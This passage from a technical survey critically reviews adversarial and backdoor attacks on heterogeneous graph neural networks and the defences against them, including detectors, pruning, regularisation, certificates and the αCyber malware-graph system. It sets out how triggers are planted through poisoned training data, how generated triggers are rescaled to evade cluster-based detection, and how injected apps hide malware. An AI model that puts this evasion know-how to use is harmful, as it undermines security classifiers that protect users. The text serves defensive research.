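
Second-order proximity did best on every dataset, but it beat first-order by at most about three points. It recovered between 42% and 61% of the points lost to the attack. Li and colleagues do not explain how they count a flagged target when computing Micro-F1. If they count it as correct whenever the model classified it correctly before the attack, these percentages are roughly the share of successful attacks that the detector caught.

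That reading is generous to the defence, because an alarm does not provide the correct label. Someone would have to check the node by hand or classify it from its own features. False alarms would add little work, because the permitted rate allows at most 13 among the 13,128 DBLP papers that Li and colleagues attacked.

Li and colleagues also tuned each threshold for the highest detection accuracy on validation data, which requires examples of attacked nodes that real defenders often lack. The attacker had access to the classifier in these tests, but GHAttack's training objective has no term for avoiding the detectors.

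### Pruning and detection against edge swaps

Gao and colleagues tested two defences on HGT. One is their pruning filter, with its separate cutoff for each relation. The other is a classifier trained to tell altered neighbourhoods from clean ones. Blackknife made three swaps per target and the other attacks made up to six single changes, with these success rates in percent:

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Pruning | Detector |
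|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Blackknife | 84.3 | 83.3 | 64.7 |
| ACM | HGAttack | 40.8 | 39.5 | 29.2 |
| ACM | GHAttack | 23.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| DBLP | Blackknife | 69.0 | 68.2 | 51.0 |
| DBLP | HGAttack | 32.0 | 26.7 | 24.7 |
| DBLP | GHAttack | 59.2 | 59.2 | 6.2 |
| IMDB | Blackknife | 63.0 | 54.2 | 44.8 |
| IMDB | HGAttack | 23.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| IMDB | GHAttack | 50.2 | 45.3 | 9.3 |

Pruning hardly affected Blackknife on ACM and DBLP, where most of the added edges pass a similarity check. Even a perfect filter would undo only half of a swap, because it would remove the false edge without restoring the genuine one.

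The detector did better, stopping roughly a quarter of Blackknife's otherwise successful attacks and 70% to 90% of GHAttack's. Keeping degrees constant and training against its own classifier probably help Blackknife escape detection. But changes in degree cannot fully explain the detector's success, since HGAttack also changes degrees and lost only about a quarter of its successes on ACM and DBLP.

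Differences of a few points mean little in these tests. RL-S2V's success rate on IMDB was 19% without a defence and 24% with the detector, although a detector cannot make an attack more successful.

Gao and colleagues also tested a defender who knows that the attacker swaps edges and builds a classifier to detect the swaps. Blackknife evaded this classifier more often when it had trained against a classifier of its own, especially on IMDB. A detector's score against an attack that was not designed to evade it is therefore likely to overstate the protection it offers.

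### Training a model to be less sensitive

*HeteroGuard: Defending Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* appears from its title to be a direct counterpart to RoHe. A 2022 workshop on machine learning on graphs accepted it, according to an announcement by its first author. Neither Li and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues tested their attacks on it, so their results give no independent evidence of how well it works.

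Yang, Zhao and Shen (2023), in *Unifying gradient regularization for Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, took a different route with a method called Grug, which works on any HGNN that passes messages. During training, Grug adds small disturbances to the node features $F$ and to the messages $M$ that travel along the edges. The disturbances start out random, and each step moves them in the direction that raises the loss $L$. For the features,

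$$\delta_t=\delta_{t-1}+\beta\,\frac{\partial_\delta L}{\lVert\partial_\delta L\rVert}$$

where $\beta$ is the step size. The model then learns to classify correctly in spite of them. When the disturbances are small, this is approximately the same as minimising

$$L+\varepsilon\,\lVert\partial_F L\rVert+\xi\,\lVert\partial_M L\rVert$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\xi$ set the strength of the two penalties. The model is thus penalised for having a loss that changes quickly when its inputs change slightly.

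Grug improved accuracy on clean graphs. With RGCN, the F1 score rose from 90.4% to 93.3% on ACM, from 93.7% to 95.1% on DBLP and from 56.1% to 59.9% on IMDB. Yang, Zhao and Shen also added random edges to ACM and DBLP, at rates from 10% to 40%, and found that Grug lost less accuracy than four other regularisation methods.

Random edges are a mild test because they aren't chosen to do harm. On their version of ACM, a rate of 40% would give each paper about 1.7 false edges on average, similar in number to a small targeted attack. But in Gao and colleagues' tests on ACM, random swaps did far less damage than optimised ones.

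Training on small disturbances may not prepare a model for false edges. Suppose RGCN averages the messages from p1's two real authors, each worth +1. If Grug can shift each message by at most 0.1, the average falls no lower than 0.9. If an attacker adds a false author whose message is worth −1, the average drops to 0.33. This drop is more than six times as large, so training on the smaller shifts does not guarantee that the model can withstand it.

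### Removing suspicious apps from a malware graph

The oldest of these defences, *αCyber* (Hou, Fan and colleagues, 2019), predates the first attacks on HGNNs. Its graph, built from Tencent Security Lab data, covers 1.4 million Android apps, the phones that run them, the system functions they call, and the signatures and companies behind them. The system learns a vector for each app from random walks along metapaths, then classifies the vectors with a support vector machine rather than a graph neural network.

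The simulated attacker wants a new malicious app to pass as harmless, and controls some infected phones on which further apps can be installed. The attacker builds extra apps that call functions harmless apps also call, and installs them on the infected phones where harmless apps are most common. These extra apps then connect the malicious app to harmless ones in the graph. Hiding one malicious app took a median of 298 injected apps and five phones. On average, the attack cut the classifier's detection rate for new malware from 97.1% to 41.9%. It is partly a poisoning attack, since the injected apps are in the graph when the model learns its vectors.

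The defence tries to find the injected apps. It gives each node $v$ a removal probability

$$I_v=\lambda f_v\left(1-(c_v-0.45)^2\right)$$

where $f_v$ is how often random walks visit the node, $c_v$ is an estimate of the probability that it is malicious, and $\lambda$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The idea is that an injected app has many connections and an ambiguous label, because it links malware to harmless apps. The defence removes nodes at random according to these probabilities, learns vectors from what is left, and can repeat this to combine several thinned graphs using attention.

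As written, the formula depends almost entirely on the number of visits. The term in brackets is 1 for an app with $c_v=0.45$, 0.80 for one that is certainly harmless and 0.70 for one that is certainly malicious. An ambiguous label therefore raises the removal probability by at most 43%, whereas the number of visits can vary far more. As a result, the defence mainly removes hubs, including popular, harmless apps.

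Hou and colleagues tested it with all 3,673 malicious apps that arrived on one day, and compared it with a version that removes nodes arbitrarily. The F1 scores, in percent, were:

| Attack | No defence | Arbitrary removal | αCyber's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 95.4 | 95.7 |
| Randomly built apps | 93.1 | 93.2 | 93.7 |
| Optimised apps | 51.7 | 80.8 | 93.5 |

The defended system caught 3,488 of the malicious apps under the optimised attack, while the undefended one caught 1,506. Removing nodes arbitrarily accounts for about 70% of the gain, so thinning the graph seems to provide much of the protection, whichever nodes are removed. An attacker who knew the rule could spread the same connections over more apps, so that each app attracts fewer visits. Hou and colleagues did not test this.

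Tencent has used the system in a security product with more than five million users. This shows the defence is practical at scale, but the deployment results do not measure how well it resists real attacks on the graph.

### Adversarial training, purification and certificates

Work on homogeneous graphs has gone further. Adversarial training looks for damaging changes while the model trains and fits the classifier to them:

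$$\min_\psi\;\max_{G'\in\mathcal B(G,\epsilon)}\;\mathbb E_v\left[\ell\left(f_\psi(G',v),y_v\right)\right]$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal B(G,\epsilon)$ is the set of graphs an attacker can reach from $G$ within the budget $\epsilon$, and $\ell$ is the loss at node $v$. Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, point out a conflict in this objective. With a large budget, the altered neighbourhoods may no longer be useful for predicting a node's label, and learning from them lowers accuracy on clean data. Most methods therefore train with small budgets and remain vulnerable to stronger attacks.

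Hubs could make this conflict worse in metapath-based models. When the attacker links p1 to a3, p1 gains 63 neighbours under PAP and each of a3's 63 papers gains p1 as a neighbour, so one edge changes the neighbourhoods of 64 of the 66 papers.

Purification separates the two aims. The classifier trains only on clean data, and a second model repairs the graph before the classifier sees it. Lee and Park train their purifier to reconstruct a clean graph from randomly altered copies, and apply it in several small steps:

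$$G^{(t+1)}=G^{(t)}+\alpha\left(f_\theta(G^{(t)})-G^{(t)}\right)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the purifier and $\alpha$ the step size. The purifier needs no node labels. This would be useful in a heterogeneous graph, where often only one node type has them, but the purifier would have to learn what a normal edge looks like in each relation.

None of the HGNN studies discussed so far tests purification, certified robustness, adversarial training on false edges, or structure learning, which learns a cleaner set of edges together with the classifier. Yang, Zhao and Shen compared Grug with FLAG, a form of adversarial training, but FLAG alters only node features.

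A certificate proves that no permitted change can alter a prediction, so it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. If the attacker can make only one change, a defender can certify a prediction for a paper in the ACM dataset by running the model on each of the 5,969 possible changes to that paper's own edges. With two changes, this method requires checking 17.8 million pairs.

Weights based on transition probabilities allow a certificate without any search, at least for a very simple classifier. Suppose a paper has $d$ real authors, all of whose papers are worth +1, and the classifier takes the sign of the random-walk average. If the attacker adds $b$ false authors whose papers are worth at least −1, the average is at least

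$$\frac{d-b}{d+b}$$

The prediction is therefore safe as long as real authors outnumber false ones, however prolific the false ones are. For p1, which has two real authors, the bound after adding one false author is 1/3. HAN's equal weights provide no such guarantee, because a large enough hub can push the average arbitrarily close to −1. Swaps lower the bound faster than additions. After $s$ swaps it is $(d-2s)/d$, so a single swap brings it to zero for p1. A real HGNN is more complex, but SeHGNN computes averages of this kind before its learned layers and would be a natural place to start.

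### What would a convincing test look like?

In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) reran seven attacks and a range of defences on homogeneous graphs, in more than 453,000 experiments. How the target nodes were chosen and how the victim model was trained changed the results enough to distort comparisons between attacks. Many earlier studies had included too few high-degree targets, which are harder to attack. Ngo and colleagues tuned each victim on clean data, averaged over several random splits, and chose targets with many edges as well as targets with few. Li and colleagues instead took their victims' settings from the original implementations.

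They also included a simple attack that needs very little computation because it picks edges by degree and features, without gradients or a surrogate. On Cora, a citation network, one change by the simple attack made an ordinary GCN misclassify 13% of targets, compared with 26% to 32% for six published attacks. Against GNNGuard, the similarity-based defence of Zhang and Zitnik, the simple attack reached 6% and the published ones 7% to 8%. On Citeseer, another citation network, it tied for the best result against GNNGuard. When elaborate attacks do no better than a simple rule, their low success rate may only mean that their surrogates poorly approximate the defended model.

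The obvious remedy is to test defences against adaptive attacks. Ngo and colleagues repeat a warning by Mujkanovic and colleagues that graph research has not yet learned this lesson from computer vision, where neglecting adaptive attacks led to many unreliable claims. Lee and Park likewise describe fixed rules such as Jaccard pruning as highly vulnerable to carefully crafted attacks. However, Ngo and colleagues found only marginal differences when they optimised one attack directly against the defended models, but they did not design attacks around the mechanism of each defence.

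Such an attack is easy to design against a similarity filter. The attacker excludes every candidate edge that the filter would delete, then runs the usual search on the rest. Gao and colleagues did something close to this when they restricted Blackknife to similar candidates, and pruning then lowered its success on ACM by only one point. The 84.8% figure for Jaccard pruning comes from a test without this restriction.

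Another problem is that a defence may benefit from having seen the clean graph. Lee and Park keep validation and test nodes out of the training graph, so a defence cannot succeed by memorising it. In Li and colleagues' evasion setting, the attacker alters the same graph the victim was trained on, so a defender who had saved a clean copy could find every false edge by comparing the two versions. The harder and more realistic case is a new paper or account whose edges have been suspect from the start.

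| Defence | Mechanism | Required information | Attack tested | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard pruning | Removes neighbours that share few words with the target | Informative features | False edges from a surrogate without the filter | Cannot run on Aminer |
| GGCL | Represents nodes as distributions | Control of training | Same as for Jaccard pruning | Worse than no defence on ACM and Aminer |
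| Proximity detectors | Flag targets with conflicting class predictions nearby | Predictions for nodes of the target's type; attacked examples for tuning | White-box attacks on the classifier, not on the detector | Recover only about half of the loss |
| Pruning by relation | Removes added edges below a similarity cutoff | Clean graph with features | Blackknife and three others, on HGT | Almost no effect on Blackknife on ACM and DBLP |
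| Neighbourhood detector | Classifies neighbourhoods as clean or altered | Data for training the detector | Blackknife and three others, on HGT | Blackknife still succeeds 45% to 65% of the time |
| Grug | Penalises sensitivity to features and messages | Control of training | Random added edges | No test against optimised edges |
| αCyber | Removes much-visited nodes and can combine several thinned graphs | Many labelled apps | Injected apps | No adaptive test; the classifier is not an HGNN |

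## What changes when the attacker can alter the training data?

To attack a trained model, the attacker has to find harmful edges for every new target. A backdoor moves most of this work to the training stage. The attacker attaches a trigger, such as a particular neighbour or a small subgraph, to some training nodes and relabels them, so the model learns to associate the trigger with one chosen class. The model classifies other nodes normally, so the victim has little reason to suspect an attack. The attacker can later get the chosen label for a node by attaching the trigger to it.

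Planting a backdoor this way takes more power than adding edges, because the attacker must also control training labels. For their attack, HGBA, Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies part or all of the dataset but does not know which model the victim will train. The attacker can then activate the backdoor using only ordinary user actions, such as opening an account or making a payment.

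### A single edge as the trigger

Backdoors for homogeneous graphs often use a small subgraph as the trigger, which requires more additions when nodes have types. For example, a trigger might consist of three papers, all linked to each other, with one linked to the target. Under PAP, each of these four links needs an author and two edges. The trigger therefore takes three papers, four authors and eight edges, or 15 additions per poisoned node, compared with seven in a homogeneous graph.

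Chen and colleagues adapted five such attacks to heterogeneous graphs. With a budget of 1% of the nodes and edges in the training set, the attacks succeeded 44% of the time on average, compared with 66% on homogeneous graphs. With 10%, the averages were 61% and 93%. Chen and colleagues conclude that HGNNs resist these attacks better. But the same budget poisons fewer nodes when each trigger uses more of it, so the gap does not show that the models themselves are more robust.

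HGBA adds only one edge per poisoned node. The attacker picks an existing node of the type being classified as the trigger and connects the poisoned nodes to it along a chosen metapath. If the trigger is a paper, an edge from a poisoned paper to the trigger's author makes the two papers neighbours under the paper-author-paper (PAP) metapath.

The small graph shows why the trigger should have few connections. If p1 gains an author whose only other paper is the trigger, the trigger is one of four PAP neighbours and gets a quarter of the weight in HAN when features are identical. If the trigger is instead one of a3's 63 papers, it gets only 1/66. Chen and colleagues choose the node with the lowest betweenness centrality, a measure of how often a node lies on the shortest paths between others. This worked best on ACM and DBLP, but some of the best-connected nodes came close, so a trigger with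 few connections is not essential.

To select the metapath, the attacker trains a homogeneous model (GCN, GAT or GraphSAGE) on each metapath's projection and takes the metapath with the highest accuracy. Alternatively, the attacker trains HAN and takes the metapath with the largest attention weight. Both methods chose PAP on ACM, APCPA on DBLP and MDM on IMDB. On ACM, the three homogeneous models averaged 89% accuracy with PAP and 77% with PSP. A victim model is likely to rely on the same metapath, so a trigger placed there carries a large weight in its prediction.

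APCPA seems an odd choice because an average DBLP author is already connected to nearly a third of the others through shared conferences, so such a link would hardly be distinctive. The RGCN in these tests has two layers and cannot use information from an author four steps away, yet the attack succeeded against it almost every time. The added edges therefore probably led to the trigger author's own papers, which would make the trigger a co-author of the poisoned nodes.

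There are two ways to activate the backdoor. An attacker who controls the target can link it to a node already connected to the trigger. In a cryptocurrency network, for example, this could mean using the same smart contract as the trigger account. To attack someone else's node, the attacker creates a copy of the trigger and connects the copy to the target. With a budget of 1%, the copy had these success rates, in percent:

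| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | RGCN | HetGNN | HAN | Average clean Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 99.8 | 97.1 | 95.1 | 90.5 | 75.9 | 100 | 90.3 → 88.8 |
| DBLP | 100 | 67.3 | 73.8 | 99.6 | 91.8 | 100 | 91.6 → 88.6 |
| IMDB | 97.8 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 75.5 | 91.0 | 57.1 → 58.6 |

The last column compares models trained on clean and poisoned data, both tested without the trigger. The apparent gain on IMDB is probably an artefact, because the clean scores for GCN and GAT match those for the weaker metapath, MAM. Replacing them with the MDM scores turns the gain into a loss of about 1.5 points.

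Linking to the trigger's existing neighbourhood worked less well on IMDB, where the average success rate was 83% instead of 89%. A copy may have an advantage because it adds only itself to the target's neighbourhood, whereas the original trigger's author is also linked to the poisoned papers. With ten poisoned papers, the trigger would be one of p1's 14 neighbours instead of one of four.

### Invented nodes with ordinary-looking connections

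*HeteroBA* (Gao and Zhao, 2025) gives each poisoned node a new neighbour, such as an invented author for an ACM paper. It draws the new node's features from the distribution of existing nodes of the same type, then connects it to nodes that are influential in the target class. *HeteroHBA* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces these fixed rules with a trained generator. It criticises HGBA for giving all poisoned nodes the same trigger and connection pattern.

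HeteroHBA first collects candidate nodes for the trigger to connect to. If the trigger is a new author, the candidates are papers that share an author with papers in the attacker's chosen class. A surrogate model ranks these candidates by how strongly they affect predictions of that class. The generator then uses the target's features to produce features for the new author and score the candidates for a connection.

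Several measures make the result look ordinary. The number of connections to each node type equals the 90th percentile among existing nodes, which avoids creating an obvious hub. Random masking and a penalty for similar connection patterns make the triggers differ from one another. The method also rescales each generated feature $x$ to match the mean and standard deviation of genuine nodes:

$$\hat x=\sigma_{\text{clean}}\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu_{\text{clean}}$$

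Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the generated nodes. If these are 5 and 3, while genuine nodes have 2 and 1, a generated value of 8 becomes 3. A final step brings the whole distribution closer to that of genuine nodes. As written, the method gives every trigger the same number of connections to each type, so a cluster of new authors with identical degrees might stand out, even though no single trigger would.

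Training alternates between the generator and a surrogate HGT. The surrogate learns from the poisoned graph, and the generator then adjusts its triggers to make the surrogate predict the chosen class more often.

Some of the attack's success may not depend on a backdoor. Suppose the invented author of p1 is also credited with three papers from the chosen class. If features are identical, those three papers get half of HAN's weight under PAP and a quarter of the random walk's, even when the model was trained on clean data. Gao, Zhao and colleagues do not report testing their triggers on a clean model, which would separate the effect of the added links from that of the poisoned training. The poisoned training clearly matters in Gao and Zhao's attack, because its success was usually low when they poisoned 1% of nodes and rose steeply as they poisoned more.

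Both studies poison a number of training nodes equal to 5% of all nodes of the classified type, or about 200 authors on DBLP. Because 70% of the nodes of that type are used for training, about one training node in 14 has a false label. HeteroHBA lowered clean accuracy by at most 4 points for any combination of dataset, victim model and chosen class. One set of results cannot be right as reported, because it shows SimpleHGN's clean accuracy on IMDB rising by 24.7 points for one class from a baseline of 79.1%, which would put it above 100%.

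### Do metapath-based models fare worse?

Zhao and colleagues found HAN the least robust of their three undefended models when attackers changed edges after training, but it is not consistently the least robust against backdoor attacks. The next table gives the success rates of backdoor attacks in percent. The rates are averaged over the three possible target classes, except in HGBA's original tests, which used one class per dataset. The HeteroBA figures are for the version that chooses connections by clustering.

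| Attack | Dataset | HAN | RGCN | HGT | SimpleHGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGBA, original tests | ACM | 100 | 90.5 | not tested | not tested |
| HGBA, original tests | DBLP | 100 | 99.6 | not tested | not tested |
| HGBA, original tests | IMDB | 91.0 | 71.2 | not tested | not tested |
| HGBA, rerun | ACM | 15.3 | not tested | 93.5 | 53.1 |
| HGBA, rerun | DBLP | 29.3 | not tested | 20.5 | 53.0 |
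| HGBA, rerun | IMDB | 3.6 | not tested | 91.7 | 95.7 |
| HeteroBA | ACM | 99.9 | not tested | 98.6 | 99.7 |
| HeteroBA | DBLP | 68.8 | not tested | 86.4 | 90.2 |
| HeteroBA | IMDB | 99.8 | not tested | 88.9 | 95.9 |
| HeteroHBA | ACM | 99.2 | not tested | 98.5 | 97.5 |
| HeteroHBA | DBLP | 100 | not tested | 94.3 | 100 |
| HeteroHBA | IMDB | 88.7 | not tested | 100 | 100 |

HAN was more vulnerable than RGCN in HGBA's original tests, though only slightly on DBLP. GCN, which is not an HGNN, was about as vulnerable as HAN. GCN's clean scores on ACM and DBLP match those for the projections the attacker chose, so all its information about neighbours came through the poisoned metapath.

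Perturbation enlargement has little to do with these results, because the attacks avoid hubs. The choice of trigger node seems to matter more. HGBA's trigger is a paper at the far end of the PAP metapath, and HAN uses its features directly. HAN's attention also ranks neighbours in largely the same order for every target. This weakens HAN against false edges, and here it lets the model learn one high score for the trigger that applies to every paper. Training on the false labels encourages the model to learn that score.

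HeteroBA and HeteroHBA place the trigger in the middle of the metapath, where HAN ignores its features, so HAN can learn only from the trigger's connections. When Gao and Zhao chose those connections at random on DBLP, the attack success rate fell to 19% against HAN but stayed at about 80% against HGT and SimpleHGN, which use the trigger's features. Ignoring the middle node's features protects HAN in this case, as it may have done against *HeTa*'s fake papers.

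The choice of surrogate may also make an attack more effective against some victim models than others. HeteroBA uses SimpleHGN as its surrogate. When it selected connections by the surrogate's attention weights, with the same trigger types as in the table, it succeeded against SimpleHGN 97% to 100% of the time. Against HAN, it succeeded 64% of the time on ACM, 67% on DBLP and 86% on IMDB.

The contradictory results for HGBA are harder to explain. Chen and colleagues report success rates between 83% and 100% against HAN across both ways of activating the backdoor, while the rerun by Gao, Zhao and colleagues produced rates between 0% and 75% against the same model for individual target classes. The rerun fixed the number of poisoned nodes instead of the number of added nodes and edges, and trained on 70% of nodes instead of 20%.

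The testing methods may also differ. Chen and colleagues attach a trigger to one test node at a time, because they found that triggers on many nodes at once can strengthen or weaken each other. Gao, Zhao and colleagues do not describe this precaution. If about 200 poisoned training papers and 200 test papers all gained the same author, the trigger would be one of more than 400 PAP neighbours. HAN would then give it very little weight unless its attention score were about 6 points above the rest. HGT and SimpleHGN could still detect the shared author from its own features. This explanation would fit the results on ACM and IMDB, but not HGT's low rate on DBLP.

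### Why do defences against false edges miss backdoors?

Chen and colleagues tested three ways of cleaning the graph before training. The first prunes links between nodes with dissimilar features, and the second also discards the labels of the nodes at both ends. The third, E-SAGE, scores how much each edge contributes to a prediction and removes suspicious edges step by step. The table gives clean Micro-F1 and the success rate of HGBA with a copied trigger, both in percent and averaged over six victims:

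| Defence | ACM: clean | ACM: success | DBLP: clean | DBLP: success | IMDB: clean | IMDB: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 92.9 | 58.6 | 88.9 |
| Pruning | 88.7 | 90.9 | 79.1 | 76.9 | 53.5 | 43.7 |
| Pruning and discarding labels | 67.1 | 93.4 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 39.4 | 31.0 |
| E-SAGE | 85.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 | 74.0 | 52.0 | 41.5 |

The test favoured the defender, because Chen and colleagues applied these methods to the metapath the attacker had chosen, which a real defender would not know. Even so, pruning had no effect on ACM, so the trigger was evidently no less similar to the nodes it was linked to than many genuinely linked nodes are to each other. On IMDB, pruning halved the attack's success rate but lowered clean accuracy by five points.

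Discarding labels removes the false ones only if the pruning finds the right links. Otherwise it mainly discards genuine labels, which would explain the large losses on clean data. The success rate can then rise even without a working backdoor, because a badly trained model may mistakenly give many nodes the attacker's label.

E-SAGE looks for edges with unusual importance. By design, HGBA uses the metapath that matters most for normal predictions, so an important edge on that metapath may not be unusual.

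Robust models did no better. GNNGuard lowered the attack's success rate against a GCN by less than one point on every dataset. RobustGCN, which represents nodes as Gaussian distributions, lowered it by five points on DBLP and hardly at all on the other datasets. RoHe was similarly ineffective. These methods were built to limit the influence of neighbours that mislead the classifier, but in poisoned training data the trigger predicts the given label very well, so the model learns to use it. RoHe also measures similarity from learned vectors, which the false labels can shape.

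*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes earlier backdoor defences as designed for subgraph triggers and unable to handle triggers in node features. HGBA uses a third kind of trigger, a single edge to an existing node.

Gao, Zhao and colleagues designed a defence for heterogeneous graphs, called cluster-based structural defence (CSD). It compares each node only with others of its own type, so it never has to compare a paper with an author. For each type, it splits the nodes into two clusters by their features and computes

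$$R=\frac{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the centres of the clusters and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ their radii. If $R$ exceeds 2, CSD treats the smaller cluster as triggers and removes all its edges. It then relabels the affected nodes by a majority vote among similar nodes of the same type. Two clusters with radii of 1 and 1.5 would raise the alarm if their centres were 6 apart, but not if they were 4 apart.

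The attack's rescaling of features is well suited to evading this test. When Gao, Zhao and colleagues removed the steps that align the features, the success rate under CSD fell sharply. They also tested an autoencoder that discards the most unusual nodes of each type, and a filter that prunes the least similar edges. HeteroHBA's success rates, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Victim | No defence | CSD | Outlier removal | Edge pruning |
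|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | HAN | 99.2 | 99.2 | 88.4 | 89.7 |
| ACM | HGT | 98.5 | 98.5 | 87.8 | 89.1 |
| ACM | SimpleHGN | 97.5 | 97.5 | 89.6 | 88.5 |
| DBLP | HAN | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 96.4 |
| DBLP | HGT | 94.3 | 94.3 | 99.5 | 92.8 |
| DBLP | SimpleHGN | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 96.2 |
| IMDB | HAN | 88.7 | 87.5 | 67.9 | 89.8 |
| IMDB | HGT | 100 | 83.9 | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| IMDB | SimpleHGN | 100 | 92.0 | 73.1 | 80.9 |

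On ACM and DBLP, the success rates with and without CSD are identical to four decimal places for every class. This could happen if $R$ never exceeded the threshold, so CSD changed nothing, and both sets of runs used the same random seeds.

CSD seems to work against cruder triggers. In Gao and Zhao's tests on ACM, UGBA, an attack for homogeneous graphs, succeeded at least 94% of the time against HGT and SimpleHGN with no defence. In the later study, it succeeded at most 10% of the time against CSD. The two studies use graphs of the same size and the same poisoning rate, but their versions of UGBA may differ.

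Gao, Zhao and colleagues say that outlier removal and edge pruning have a minor effect in most cases. That is fair for DBLP, but on IMDB outlier removal cut the attack's success rate by 21 to 28 points. They also acknowledge, without giving figures, that defences that perturb edges can noticeably weaken the attack.

Neither study tests the simplest check for IMDB, which is to look for films with more than one director. HGBA links each poisoned film to the trigger film's director, and HeteroHBA links it to an invented one. Both attacks give the film a second director, so a defender who knows that the data should list only one per film could find the poisoned films before training.
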